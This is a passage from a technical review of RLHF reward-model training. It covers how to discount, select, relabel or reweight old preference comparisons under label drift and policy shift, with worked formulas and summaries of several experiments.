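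These changes were severe, since real guidelines or opinions would rarely reverse most judgements at once. In the UltraFeedback tests, Son and colleagues varied the share of pairs on which the old and new labels disagreed from 50% to 100%. At 70% or below, the discount did no better than ordinary DPO. For the survey data, they kept only answers whose popularity differed by at least 20 percentage points between the two countries.

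For the sudden changes in the harmlessness data, they also chose γ from the date of the change:

γ = 1 − ln(100)/(100 − t_change).

If the change comes 20 time steps before the end, γ is 0.77, and less than 1% of the weight remains on the old labels. Developers who knew the date that precisely could drop the affected labels or collect new ones instead of discounting every label by age. An exponential discount is more useful when the date is unknown. The survey and UltraFeedback tests, which used a fixed γ, are better evidence for that case.

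Son and colleagues report that discounting did not reduce accuracy when the labels did not drift, and conclude that it is safe to use when developers don't know whether drift has occurred. The test was too small to establish this. A γ of 0.95 over 100 time steps leaves an effective sample size of about 39% of the data. Based on the trend Stiennon and colleagues found, reducing the data to that share would lower accuracy by about 1.5 points. The UltraFeedback test set had 500 pairs, which gives a standard error of about 2 points, so a loss of this size could easily have gone unnoticed.

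The time steps in these datasets were independent of the responses, so the tests covered label drift but not response shift. The team measured only how well the policy's implicit reward ranked pairs and did not test whether people preferred the policy's answers.

They also tried adding the time step to the prompt, so that the model could learn for itself how preferences had changed. This hardly improved on ordinary DPO. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) instead give the model a few fresh comparisons with each query, so that it can infer the judge's current preferences. They prove that, in a simplified setting, this cannot work for every new judge with comparisons alone, and they add the judge's response time as a second signal.

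### How much real judgements drift

The best evidence on whether people's judgements change comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. Visitors could choose either answer, declare a tie or reject both as bad.

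For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17% over the whole period and rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. The share rose in all 14 pairs that had many votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The trend remained after controlling for the prompts' language, subject and difficulty. It also appeared within individual voters, identified by network address, so a change in who was voting can't fully explain it, and people had become stricter or better at spotting flaws.

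Their choices between the two answers were much more stable. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend, with a 95% confidence interval of −1.9 to 1.9 points over 7.4 months. If a fraction f of these choices had reversed, regardless of which model was stronger, the stronger model's share would have fallen by 0.33f, because it won 66.5% of them. A fall of 1.9 points, the largest within the interval, corresponds to an f of about 6%, far below the 50% to 100% in Son and colleagues' UltraFeedback tests.

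In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of each choice depends only on the difference between two scores, so it stays the same if judges become stricter and take one point off every response. Comparisons are therefore protected against changes in strictness, unlike ratings such as "acceptable". For ratings, Chen and colleagues have a better remedy than discounting. They estimated each month's shift from other models' pairs and subtracted it, which reduced the average upward trend for 18 frequently judged models from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

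*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) uses the same property over a much shorter period. People score an agent's behaviour live, and their standards drift as they watch. The method turns the scores into comparisons only within windows of 10 consecutive clips, or about five seconds. Each window gives up to 45 pairs, and the method treats very small score differences as no preference. It does not discount old windows, because a comparison from an early window stays valid as long as only the judge's strictness has changed.

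The Arena data can't rule out label drift in comparisons. Visitors wrote new prompts and saw new responses each time, so nobody judged the same pair twice. A growing taste for shorter responses, for example, could have reversed many individual choices without changing how often the stronger model won overall. The stronger model's share also fell by up to 9 points during 2023, although that year had few votes and few models. Arena's voters have no annotation guidelines, so the data would not show the sudden change that a company can cause by rewriting its guidelines.

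Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people to judge the same pairs repeatedly. Their 404 participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, and more often on harder choices.

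Much of this is probably noise, since the figure includes inconsistency within a single session. To look for lasting change, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. Models tended to agree less when their sessions were further apart in time, but the correlation was only −0.12. For the 153 least consistent participants, models trained on one session usually became less accurate on later choices. Other participants came to rely on fewer features of the patients, which could mean they had settled their views or were tired.

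Discounting old comparisons helps only if people's preferences have changed. If people answer inconsistently around a fixed preference, a new label is no more accurate than an old one. Averaging as many labels as possible then gives the best estimate, and discounting would discard useful data. Developers should therefore run the relabelling check described earlier before they adopt a discount for label drift.

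### Calendar time and policy distance

Some developers may want to discount by age because the policy's responses have changed, even if people's preferences haven't. But age is a poor measure of how much the responses have changed. A smooth discount is based on the assumption that relevance declines steadily, whereas in Nie and colleagues' table, nearly all of the September reward model's drop in accuracy came on the first unseen batch.

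The distance between policies tracks response shift better than age does. If D_j is the KL divergence of the current policy from the policy that produced batch j, developers can give the whole batch a weight of e^(−λD_j), where λ sets how quickly the weight falls as D_j grows. The table compares a discount of γ = 0.7 per round with a distance discount at λ = 0.1 for a hypothetical team that abandoned its third policy and built the fourth from the second. The distances are invented.

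| Batch | Age in rounds | Weight by age | Distance from current policy | Weight by distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.34 | 12 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.49 | 3 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.70 | 15 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

The calendar discount gives the third batch more weight than the second, although the second batch's responses are much closer to the current policy's. A similar problem arises when the policy is reset to its starting point every round, as in the most robust version of Wolf and colleagues' procedure. At the start of each policy-training run, the policy's responses resemble those in the oldest batch, which an age discount weights least.

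Distance weights are a coarse form of importance weighting. Every pair in a batch gets the same weight, which avoids extreme weights but also means that the few old pairs resembling current responses can't count more than the rest of their batch. Distance weights also don't account for label drift. A team facing both problems could multiply the distance weight by the age weight, setting γ from relabelling tests and λ from accuracy on new responses. This remains a proposal, since the experiments described here discount by age alone.

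However developers measure age, discounting comparisons that are still valid loses information. Suppose a team collected 1,000 comparisons on medication doses a year ago and has collected none since. At γ = 0.95 per week, those comparisons now have the same total weight as 69 new ones, even if every label is still correct. Ge and colleagues' result implies that a reward model that can represent the true preferences gains nothing in return.

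A single discount is also unlikely to suit every topic. Suppose one topic accounts for 1% of comparisons, and preferences about it drift as fast in calendar time as preferences about everything else. Preferences then drift 100 times as far between consecutive comparisons on that topic as between consecutive comparisons overall, so the best window contains about 1/22 as many comparisons (100^(2/3) is about 22). But because comparisons on the topic arrive 1/100 as often, the window has to go back about 4.6 times as far. If preferences on the topic also drift more slowly, as they may for medication doses compared with slang, the window should be longer still. A discount tuned to the average comparison will therefore reduce the weight of comparisons on rare and stable topics too quickly.

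## Choosing, reusing and relabelling old comparisons

Developers can avoid penalising rare or stable topics by assessing each old comparison separately instead of by its date. They can pick the pairs most worth training on again, or have judges relabel pairs whose labels look outdated. Some recent methods store no old pairs and update the reward model once on each batch as it arrives.

### Rules for choosing pairs

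Suppose a team has 100,000 old comparisons but only enough computing time to replay 20,000. The table lists five ways of choosing them.

| Rule | What developers compute | What it favours | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Nothing | Nothing, so the largest batches dominate | Spends much of the training on pairs that the model already ranks |
| Stratified | The round or topic of each pair | Small groups | Repeats the same few pairs if a group is very small |
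| Current loss | The reward model's loss on each pair | Pairs whose labels contradict the model | Picks out wrong labels |
| Uncertainty | How much several reward models disagree | Pairs unlike the rest of the data | Misses errors that all the models share |
| Closeness | How likely the current policy is to give both responses | Responses like current ones | Collects near-duplicates and keeps outdated labels |

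Uniform sampling keeps the pool's proportions only on average. If a topic makes up 1% of the pool, 1,000 draws will include an average of 10 pairs on that topic, but fewer than five about 3% of the time. Stratified sampling lets developers set the number of draws from each topic. But if they want 200 draws from a topic with only 40 pairs, each pair will appear five times on average, which risks overfitting.

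Choosing old comparisons by closeness is like importance weighting with every weight rounded to 0 or 1. This avoids extreme weights, but developers still have to correct for response length.

### Prioritised experience replay

The idea of replaying some data more often than others comes from agents that learn by trial and error. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, gave each stored step of an agent's experience a priority p_i and drew step i with probability

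P(i) = p_i^α / (sum over k of p_k^α).

Each step's priority was the size of the agent's prediction error on that step, plus a small constant so that every step could be selected. The parameter α sets how strongly sampling favours high priorities, and at α = 0 all steps are equally likely. Prioritised replay beat uniform replay on 41 of 49 Atari games.

The closest equivalent for a reward model is the factor σ(−m), the probability the model gives to the option the judge rejected. But comparisons are much noisier than most Atari rewards, and Schaul and colleagues warn that prediction error can be a poor guide when rewards are noisy. Schaul and colleagues also draw at random because always replaying the pairs with the largest errors would concentrate training on a small part of the data and encourage overfitting.

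Sampling by priority also changes the rewards the model converges to. Suppose that 88% of judges prefer response A to response B and that the reward model correctly gives A a lead of 2. Under uniform sampling, the updates cancel on average, because 88% of labels widen the gap with a gradient of size 0.12 and 12% narrow it with a gradient of size 0.88. If developers instead draw labels in proportion to σ(−m), the two kinds of label come up equally often, and the gap narrows because the labels favouring B have the larger gradient.

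For a flexible reward model with up-to-date priorities, the pushes balance when

p(1 − q)^(1+α) = (1 − p)q^(1+α),

where p is the true share of judges who prefer A and q is the model's prediction. Rearranging and taking logarithms gives

learned gap = true gap / (1 + α).

At α = 1, A's lead falls from 2 to 1 and its predicted share falls from 88% to 73%. The ranking is still right, but halving every gap effectively doubles the strength of the KL penalty in policy training.

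Schaul and colleagues correct the bias by multiplying each update by

w_i = (1 / (N · P(i)))^β,

where N is the number of stored items. At β = 1, an item drawn five times as often as under uniform sampling gets a fifth of the weight, so the average update is the same as before. They raised β gradually from 0.4 or 0.5 to 1, on the reasoning that a small bias matters little early on, when the agent's behaviour and targets are changing anyway. A reward model's training set stays fixed, so developers have less reason to accept the bias.

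The full correction makes the training match the old pool. To match the current policy, developers would also have to multiply w_i by the pair's importance weight. Priority sampling itself can only speed up training, and the computation needed to set the priorities limits that gain. Scoring a pair takes roughly a third of the computation of training on it, so scoring 10,000 pairs and training on the top 2,500 takes about as much computation as training on 5,800.

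### Wrong labels and outdated priorities

Sampling by high loss is particularly risky in a pool with label drift. Suppose a reward model ranks every pair correctly by a margin of 5, and 5% of the old labels are outdated and contradict its ranking. Sampling in proportion to σ(−m) then draws outdated labels 89% of the time. At α = 0.6, the value Schaul and colleagues chose for this type of priority, the share is still 51%. The correction with β = 1 only brings the influence of the outdated labels back to what it would be under uniform sampling.

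Disagreement between several reward models can help separate wrong labels from informative ones. If the models disagree about a pair and its loss is high, the pair is probably informative. If they all confidently predict the opposite of the label, the label is suspect, and developers should have someone check it before training on the pair again. This method fails when the models share a mistake. If they have all learned to score longer answers higher, a correct label in favour of a short answer will look like an error.

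Priorities can also go stale. Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, applied prioritised replay to training language-model policies with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Plain prioritised replay consistently made results worse, because old attempts with high priorities kept dominating the sample after they had stopped being useful. Multiplying each priority by a factor that shrinks with age instead improved results over training that used every attempt only once, by 46% on a search task and 367% on Sokoban, a puzzle game.

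These experiments replayed a policy's attempts at tasks, not comparisons. Reward-model developers can address the problem more directly by rescoring the whole pool with the latest reward model before each round. An age factor would mainly be useful if rescoring were impractical.

### Query-policy misalignment

The best evidence for favouring pairs near the current policy comes from simulated robots. In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) trained robots to walk, run and open doors from comparisons of short clips of their behaviour. A script picked the clip with the higher true reward. Existing methods usually searched a large store of past behaviour for clips on which several reward models gave conflicting predictions. Hu and colleagues found that many of these clips showed behaviour the current policy rarely produced, a problem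 they call query-policy misalignment.

Query-Policy Alignment (QPA) instead picks clips at random from the latest trajectories (the last ten in most tasks). It also takes half of the policy's training data from these trajectories and cuts each labelled pair into 20 shorter pairs. The table compares QPA with PEBBLE, a standard method that selects clips by disagreement, and SURF, which adds machine-generated labels to PEBBLE. The last column shows results from training on the true reward.

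| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 60 | 205 | 544 | 672 | 949 |
| Walker, walking | 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| Walker, walking | 150 | 571 | 830 | 862 | 949 |
| Cheetah, running | 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
| Quadruped, running | 600 | 167 | 342 | 404 | 660 |
| Opening a door | 3,000 | 79.6% | 50.0% | 84.4% | 100% |

QPA had the highest average of the three comparison-based methods in all 15 combinations of task and number of comparisons. Many of the differences are uncertain because each average comes from five runs that varied widely. On the walking task with 100 comparisons, QPA's lead is more than four standard errors over PEBBLE and about two over SURF. On the three tasks with doors and drawers, its leads of 5 to 7 points over PEBBLE could easily be due to chance.

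The choice of clips seems to account for a good part of the gain. Changing only this part of PEBBLE clearly improved results on the three tasks where the team tried it. Taking 20% or 50% of the clips from the whole store instead of the recent trajectories made QPA worse, and keeping the latest 50 trajectories instead of ten removed its advantage on the quadruped running task. A very small store can also be a problem, because the two clips in a pair are then often too similar for a comparison to be informative.

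Hu and colleagues give a bound that helps explain the result. If the reward model's average error on the current policy's behaviour is e, and learning the long-run value of that behaviour adds an error of a, then the estimated value is off by at most

e/(1 − γ) + a,

where γ is the discount on future rewards. At γ = 0.99, the reward error counts a hundredfold, but errors on behaviour the policy never shows don't count at all. The bound covers only how well the current policy can be evaluated. To improve, a policy also needs reliable scores for behaviour that it rarely shows yet.

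This evidence bears only indirectly on old comparisons, because QPA changes which new pairs get labels while its reward model keeps training on every comparison collected so far. A badly chosen new pair wastes a scarce label, whereas reusing an old pair takes only computing time. The results therefore support labelling fresh behaviour but are not a reason to delete old labels.

The benefit may also be smaller for language models, whose datasets are much larger. On the walking task, QPA's lead over PEBBLE fell from 467 points with 60 comparisons to 292 with 150. The lead also shrank between the smallest and largest numbers of comparisons for the cheetah and the running quadruped, though it grew for a humanoid learning to stand. Choosing which part of the task to learn matters a lot with 60 comparisons, because the reward model can learn only a small part of it.

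### Using each batch once

A team that updates its reward model on every new batch and never returns to old ones doesn't need a rule for choosing old comparisons. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) tested this approach at Google DeepMind in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, comparing four methods with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. The judge was a larger reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which sampled its choices between responses from its Bradley-Terry probabilities.

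- **Offline.** The starting policy produces all the pairs. The team then trains one reward model and one policy.
- **Periodic.** After every 400 batches of 64 comparisons, the team trains a new reward model on all the data so far and a new policy from the starting point. The new policy produces the next pairs.
- **Online.** After every batch of 64, the team adjusts the existing reward model on that batch only, and then adjusts the policy.
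- **Information-directed.** This is the online method with a different choice of pairs. For each prompt, the policy writes 16 responses, and the judge sees the two whose comparison the reward model is most uncertain about.

The information-directed method used fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline training on 200,000. The team projects a thousandfold gain in label efficiency at a million labels, but that figure comes from extending fitted curves far beyond the data.

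Several changes contributed to the tenfold saving, and the paper shows their separate effects as curves without giving figures.

**Fresh sampling.** The periodic and online methods both did much better than the offline one. Retraining more often increases the gain from the periodic method, but it also means training more models.

**The policy update.** Earlier online methods collapsed after a number of batches. The policy learns from each pair in both orders. Each signal is the predicted chance that the first response beats the second, minus one half, so a pair might give signals of +0.3 and −0.3. The team prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant to both signals, which it calls an affirmative nudge. Stopping early or lowering the learning rate also prevented the collapse but gave worse results, so the online method needed the nudge to perform as it did.

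**Uncertainty-guided queries.** The team added 100 small networks to the reward model and used the variation in their predictions to measure uncertainty. Using this measure to choose pairs gave a large further improvement over the online method, which picks two of the 16 responses at random.

The periodic method first retrains after 25,600 comparisons, so at 20,000 labels it is still identical to the offline method. The headline figure therefore compares the new method with one that has had no fresh data, not with regular retraining on a growing pool. This means the result is not evidence against replaying old comparisons.

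Even beyond that point, the two methods differ in more than their use of old data. The online method refreshes the policy 400 times as often as the periodic one, includes the nudge and trains the policy on the best and worst of 16 responses. To find out whether old comparisons help, the team would need to test an online version that also replays some of them. The experiment does show that a reward model can do very well without replay.

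The conditions also favoured training on only the latest batch. The prompts came in random order, so every batch covered roughly the same topics, and the judge's standard never changed. If a company collected medical comparisons in spring and coding comparisons in autumn, a reward model trained only on the latest batch could lose what it learned in spring.

### Keeping a summary instead of the pairs

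A method with a more explicit memory can reduce this risk. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline*, a paper also known as *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling*, replace the old comparisons with two objects. One is the current parameter vector θ. The other is a matrix H that records how much evidence past comparisons gave about each direction in parameter space:

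H = λI + sum over i of σ(m_i)(1 − σ(m_i)) z_i z_iᵀ.

Here z_i is the difference between the features of the two responses in pair i, m_i is the gap between their scores, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant. When a new comparison arrives with gradient g, the update is approximately

θ_new = θ − ηH⁻¹g,

where η sets the step size. The new pair then adds its own term to H, and developers can delete it.

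Suppose a reward model has two features, length and accuracy. It has been trained on 1,000 comparisons of responses that differ by one unit in length and 10 of responses that differ by one unit in accuracy, all with predicted odds near even. Each comparison adds about 0.25 to its feature's entry in H, so with λ = 1 the entry for length is 251 and the entry for accuracy is 3.5. A new pair that differs equally in both features will then move the weight on accuracy about 72 times as far as the weight on length, so the model mostly keeps what it learned about length even though the old comparisons are gone.

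Li and colleagues prove that, when the learner can choose its own queries, this method has the same error rate as refitting on all past data. They tested it by training on 6,400 comparisons from UltraFeedback, with features from Llama 3 8B.

| Choice of pairs | Update | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Refit on all data so far | 69.5% | 4,876 s |
| Random | One pass | 69.0% | 1,456 s |
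| By uncertainty | Refit on all data so far | 69.8% | 4,982 s |
| By uncertainty | One pass | 70.4% | 1,489 s |

The one-pass update was half a point worse with random pairs and about half a point better with uncertain ones. These differences are similar to the variation between runs, so the summary kept nearly all the information that mattered for accuracy in this test. The update took less than a third of the time.

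The main limitation is that the theory covers only the final layer of the reward model and assumes that everything below it is frozen, so that the features stay fixed. Developers normally train the whole network, which changes the features, so the directions H describes no longer mean the same thing. Li and colleagues leave this case to future work.

Keeping only a summary also makes mistakes hard to undo. If a team later learns that one vendor's labels were careless, it can't remove their effect from θ and H unless it kept the pairs. Text takes up little storage compared with a model's parameters, so there is rarely a good reason to delete it. Developers can use one-pass updates to save computing time and still keep the comparisons in case they need to relabel or remove some.

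### Relabelling by current standards

Relabelling directly addresses label drift, but each new label costs about as much as a label on a fresh pair. Labelling a fresh pair is usually better because it also contains the current policy's responses. Relabelling makes more sense when the old responses are hard to replace, such as answers written by experts or dangerous answers that the current policy no longer gives but the reward model still has to recognise.

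Developers can save money by relabelling the most suspicious pairs first. Suppose judges' preferences have reversed on 1,000 of 10,000 old pairs. A reward model trained only on recent labels scores the response judges now prefer 2 points higher in every pair, which matches the strength of their preference. Its rankings will contradict about 881 old labels on the reversed pairs and, because of ordinary noise, about 1,073 on the others. Relabelling these 1,954 pairs would cover 88% of the reversed pairs, compared with about 20% for a random sample of the same size.

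The reward model must not have been trained on the labels under review, or it may have learned the outdated ones.

Replacing only the suspicious labels biases the data towards the model, because nobody rechecks the labels that already agree with it. In pairs where preferences have not changed, 88% of the old labels agree with the model. If judges replace the other 12% with new labels, 88% of those will agree too, which raises total agreement to 98.6%. A reward model trained on the result would be far too confident, learning a lead of 4.2 instead of 2.

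Keeping both the old and new label avoids this problem and brings the share back to exactly 88%, but it also keeps the outdated labels on the pairs where preferences did change. A cleaner approach is to decide whether to keep the old labels for a whole topic or guideline at once. For example, developers can run the relabelling check described earlier on the pairs that a new rule on emojis affects. If many preferences have reversed, they can discard all the old labels on such pairs, including those that agree with the model, and relabel as many pairs as they can afford.

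### Pseudo-labels for current responses

Labels would be free if a model supplied them, but training a reward model on its own scores is circular. PEBBLE and the methods built on it use the scores to train the policy instead, and rescore all the stored behaviour whenever the reward model changes. This is sound because the policy is supposed to learn from the latest reward model.

If the training target for a pair is the model's own predicted probability, the push on that pair is

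σ(m) − σ(m) = 0,

so the model learns nothing. If the target is simply the response with the higher score, training widens the gap whether or not the ranking is right. In the earlier example of a straight line fitted to a curve, the old reward model wrongly ranked the 500-word response above the 400-word one. A pseudo-label would record the longer one as the winner, and retraining would make the model more confident in its mistake. Keeping only confident predictions wouldn't help, because this model is most confident when the difference in length is largest.

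Reward Learning on Policy (Hao Lang, Fei Huang and Yongbin Li, 2024) retrains the reward model on samples from the current policy. One version uses the samples without labels to improve the reward model's internal features, and the other gives them synthetic labels. Ackermann and colleagues found no public code for the second version, so they wrote their own and compared it with PPO.

| Task and policy | PPO | With synthetic labels |
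|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 57.1% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 72.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 23.6% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 60.8% |

Synthetic labels helped in only one of the four settings. Only the first row averages several runs, and its results with synthetic labels varied by nearly 10 points. For summaries, PPO also trained on 300,000 responses, while the other method trained on only 200,000. The comparison gives reason for caution but isn't conclusive, especially as the original developers might have tuned their method better.

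Results from the robot experiments are more mixed. SURF, which labels extra pairs when its reward model is at least 99% confident, beat PEBBLE in nine of the 15 combinations of task and budget that Hu and colleagues tested. In all four tasks tested with several budgets, it beat PEBBLE at the smallest one. It did worse than PEBBLE on the three door and drawer tasks, which had 2,000 or 3,000 comparisons each. SURF also crops clips to get more training data, so the pseudo-labels may not explain all of these differences. Pseudo-labels may be worth trying when labels are very scarce.

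A different model can provide more independent labels. Developers could give a strong language model the current guidelines, ask it to judge old or new pairs, and check a sample of its labels against human judgments. It would not simply repeat the reward model's errors, unless the two had learned from the same data.

### Adapting features without labels

DIAL, the method in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, avoids pseudo-labels by changing how the reward model represents responses. It adds a second output, called a critic, to the network and repeats three steps.

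1. Train the critic to give labelled old responses higher scores than unlabelled new ones, with a penalty that keeps its scores from changing too sharply. The difference between the average scores estimates the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of features would have to move to match the other.
2. Adjust the network's features to make this distance smaller.
3. Train the reward output on the old comparisons as usual.

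The paper shows that the error on new responses is at most the error on old ones plus a term proportional to the distance between the two sets. This bound is useful only if the same features predict preference in both sets.

In tests with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, DIAL worked best when the two sets differed in form but not in content. A reward model trained on English Reddit answers ranked translations into Korean, Thai and Chinese with an average accuracy of 62.1%. DIAL raised this to 66.1%, about the same accuracy as a model trained on labelled translations. When the shift was from formal to informal writing, DIAL raised accuracy from 67.1% to 70.3%.

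DIAL worked much less well when the content changed. A model trained to score short fragments of arguments had a rank correlation of 0.51 with human scores of full student essays. DIAL raised this to 0.56, which was no better than two simpler methods and far below the 0.86 achieved with labelled essays.

When a policy improves between rounds, the content of its responses changes as well as their form. Suppose half of the old responses were complete answers and 90% of the current ones are. To make the two sets of features match perfectly, the network would have to represent 40% of the current responses as incomplete when they are complete. The reward model would then give these good answers low scores. Translation doesn't cause this problem, because it leaves the shares of good and bad answers unchanged.

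A smaller distance between the features doesn't show that the rankings have improved, so developers who try DIAL on a changing policy should test it on a few hundred freshly labelled pairs.

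## How much old and new data to mix

After deciding which old comparisons to keep, a team still has to choose the ratio of old to new data. The best ratio depends mainly on how far the old data would mislead the reward model and how noisy the new batch is. Simply pooling the data weights each batch by its size, which is ideal only if the old comparisons are not misleading at all.

### The best weight for a biased estimate

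Suppose a team wants to estimate one quantity, such as the score gap between two responses. The old comparisons give an estimate that is off by b on average, because of label drift or because a misspecified reward model fits old responses at the expense of current ones. The new comparisons give an unbiased estimate. If a single comparison has noise of variance σ² and the old estimate gets a share s of the weight, the mean squared error is

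error = s²(b² + σ²/n_old) + (1 − s)²σ²/n_new.

Setting the slope with respect to s to zero gives the best share:

s = (σ²/n_new) / (b² + σ²/n_old + σ²/n_new).

With 9,000 old pairs, 1,000 new pairs, σ² = 1 and b = 0.03, the best share for the old data is about 0.50, while pooling gives it 0.90. The error is 0.00100 with the new pairs alone, 0.00083 with pooling and 0.00050 with the best mixture.

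Dividing each share by the number of pairs gives the weight that one old pair deserves relative to a new one:

relative weight = 1 / (1 + n_old b²/σ²).

In the example, each old pair gets about a ninth of the weight of a new one. The weight depends on the size of the old pool, because adding old pairs reduces the noise but not the bias. It doesn't depend on the size of the new batch. Together the 9,000 old pairs are worth 989 new ones, and an unlimited supply would be worth only σ²/b², or 1,111.

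| Bias b | Best share for old data | New pairs that the old pool is worth | Error with pooling | Error with best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 9,000 | 0.00010 | 0.00010 |
| 0.01 | 0.83 | 4,737 | 0.00018 | 0.00017 |
| 0.03 | 0.50 | 989 | 0.00083 | 0.00050 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 99 | 0.00820 | 0.00091 |

These biases are small in practice. If we are estimating the share of judges who prefer response A, and that share is near 50%, σ is about 0.5. A b of 0.03 in the table is then a drift of 1.5 percentage points, and a b of 0.1 is a drift of 5 points. With a 5-point drift, pooling is eight times worse than discarding the old data.

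Pooling beats using the new batch alone only if

b² < σ²/n_old + σ²/n_new.

The right-hand side is the squared standard error of the difference between the old and new estimates. At the break-even point, here b = 0.033, the two estimates differ by an average of one standard error, which is too little for a significance test to detect reliably. A team that pools its data whenever it finds no significant drift may therefore do worse than if it used only the new batch.

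The exact ratio matters much less. At b = 0.03, any share of old data between 0.30 and 0.70 keeps the error within about 16% of the minimum.

Keeping every old pair at a lower weight is more accurate than dropping old pairs to reach the same ratio. The team could get equal shares by keeping 1,000 random old pairs and dropping the other 8,000, which would cut reward-model training by 80%. But the error would be 0.00073, compared with 0.00050 under weighting, because the smaller old sample is noisier and just as biased.

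### Many parameters and several rounds

*Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data* (Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu, 2024) does the same calculation for a model with d parameters. The bias term becomes the squared distance between the best parameters for the old data and those for the new data, and the noise terms are multiplied by d.

When a reward model has many parameters, the mixing ratio that works best overall can work badly for the few that have changed. Suppose there are 100 parameters, 9,000 old pairs and 1,000 new ones, and only one parameter has drifted, by 0.1. The best overall share for the old data is 0.83. Compared with using only the new pairs, this cuts the error in the 99 unchanged parameters to about a tenth, but makes the error in the drifted one seven times as large. If that parameter represents emoji use after a change in guidelines, the reward model will be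 better on average but still mostly follow the old emoji rule. Using a different ratio for each topic would prevent this, provided there are enough new pairs on each topic.

With several rounds of data, the best weights depend on whether the biases point in the same direction. Suppose there are four batches of 10,000 comparisons with biases of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, from newest to oldest, and σ² = 1. If the biases are unrelated, each batch should be weighted in proportion to 1/(b² + σ²/n), which gives 56%, 28%, 11% and 6%. If preferences have drifted steadily in one direction, the biases add up, and the best weights are 67%, 33%, 0% and 0%. Pooling would give each batch 25% in both cases.

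Developers don't know b, so they have to choose the ratio from measurements. Jain and colleagues propose a formula that needs only models trained on one source at a time. Let E_new be the excess error (the error above the lowest achievable) of a model trained only on new data, E_old the excess error on new test data of a model trained only on old data, and E_∞ the part of E_old that would remain with unlimited old data. The predicted excess error of a mixture is

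s²E_∞ + [s²(E_old − E_∞)^(1/β) + (1 − s)²E_new^(1/β)]^β,

where β describes how quickly more data reduces the error. At β = 1, the formula matches the calculation above, and the best share for old data is simply E_new/(E_new + E_old). If the excess errors are 4 for new data alone and 5 for old data alone, the old data should get 44% of the weight, and the mixture's excess error is 2.2.

Jain and colleagues tested weighted mixtures on film reviews, images and medical records. In the film-review tests, a well-chosen weight consistently beat training on either source alone, while pooling the sources without weights could give worse results as the less relevant source grew. Choosing the weight by its error on held-out target data worked nearly as well as knowing the best weight in advance. None of these tests used preference comparisons, but the held-out method is easy to apply to them. A team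 can train reward models with old pairs at full weight, a third, a tenth and zero, and keep the model with the lowest loss on held-out new comparisons.

The calculation always gives old data some weight, however biased they are. A general bound from learning theory suggests that old data can become useless. For classifiers, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, it limits the extra error to

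√(ν(s²/n_old + (1 − s)²/n_new)) + sA,

where ν is the VC dimension introduced earlier. A measures the mismatch between the two sources, including the lowest combined error that any single classifier in the family can reach on both. Here the mismatch adds error in proportion to s, not s², so even a small share of old data has a noticeable cost. Once n_new exceeds ν/A², the bound is lowest with no old data at all, even if the supply is unlimited. With ν = 1,601 and A = 0.715, the cut-off is about 3,130 new examples.

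This is a worst-case bound, and Jain and colleagues point out that such bounds don't show the full benefit of weighting. The two results still have similar practical implications for badly biased data. At b = 0.1, the best mixture in the table improves on the new pairs alone by only 9%, so a team that dropped the old pairs would lose little accuracy on current responses.

### Four rounds with an unchanging judge

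Wolf and colleagues ran the most direct test of how to combine rounds. Their prompts came from AlpacaFarm, a public set of instructions for simulating human feedback. In each of four rounds, the latest policy generated two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labeled the better one. They trained a 70-million-parameter reward model for five passes over the comparisons, then trained a 410-million-parameter policy against it for 6,000 steps. They also repeated some experiments with a 160-million-parameter reward model.

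| Rule for the training set | Comparisons used in round four | Gold score in round four |
|---|---|---|
| Latest round only | 1,000 new ones | Much better than in round one |
| Fixed-size sample | 1,000, drawn equally from all rounds | Slightly better than the latest round only |
| Concatenation | All 4,000 | Highest, especially at a KL divergence of 50 to 200 |

The first-round policies collapsed once their KL divergence passed about 200, and their gold scores became negative. By the fourth round, all three rules kept gold scores positive even at high divergences. Most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained under every rule.

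Concatenation performed best, but it used up to four times as much data as the other two rules. That comparison is fair for a team deciding what to do with labels it already has, but it doesn't show that an old pair is as useful as a new one. To test that, Wolf and colleagues would have needed a run with 4,000 comparisons from the latest policy. They attribute the result to the larger training set, as Gao and colleagues' results would suggest.

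The equal-sized comparison is more informative about the value of old pairs. Replacing three quarters of the latest batch with older pairs did no harm and may have helped slightly. The difference was small, though, and the latest-round rule was run with only four random seeds, compared with eight for the others. Including each prompt only once in the sample changed little.

The experiment's design favoured old data. The gold model never changed, so the labels didn't drift, and any bias had to come from the small reward models' inability to match it. The policy also returned to its starting point each round, which kept early responses relevant.

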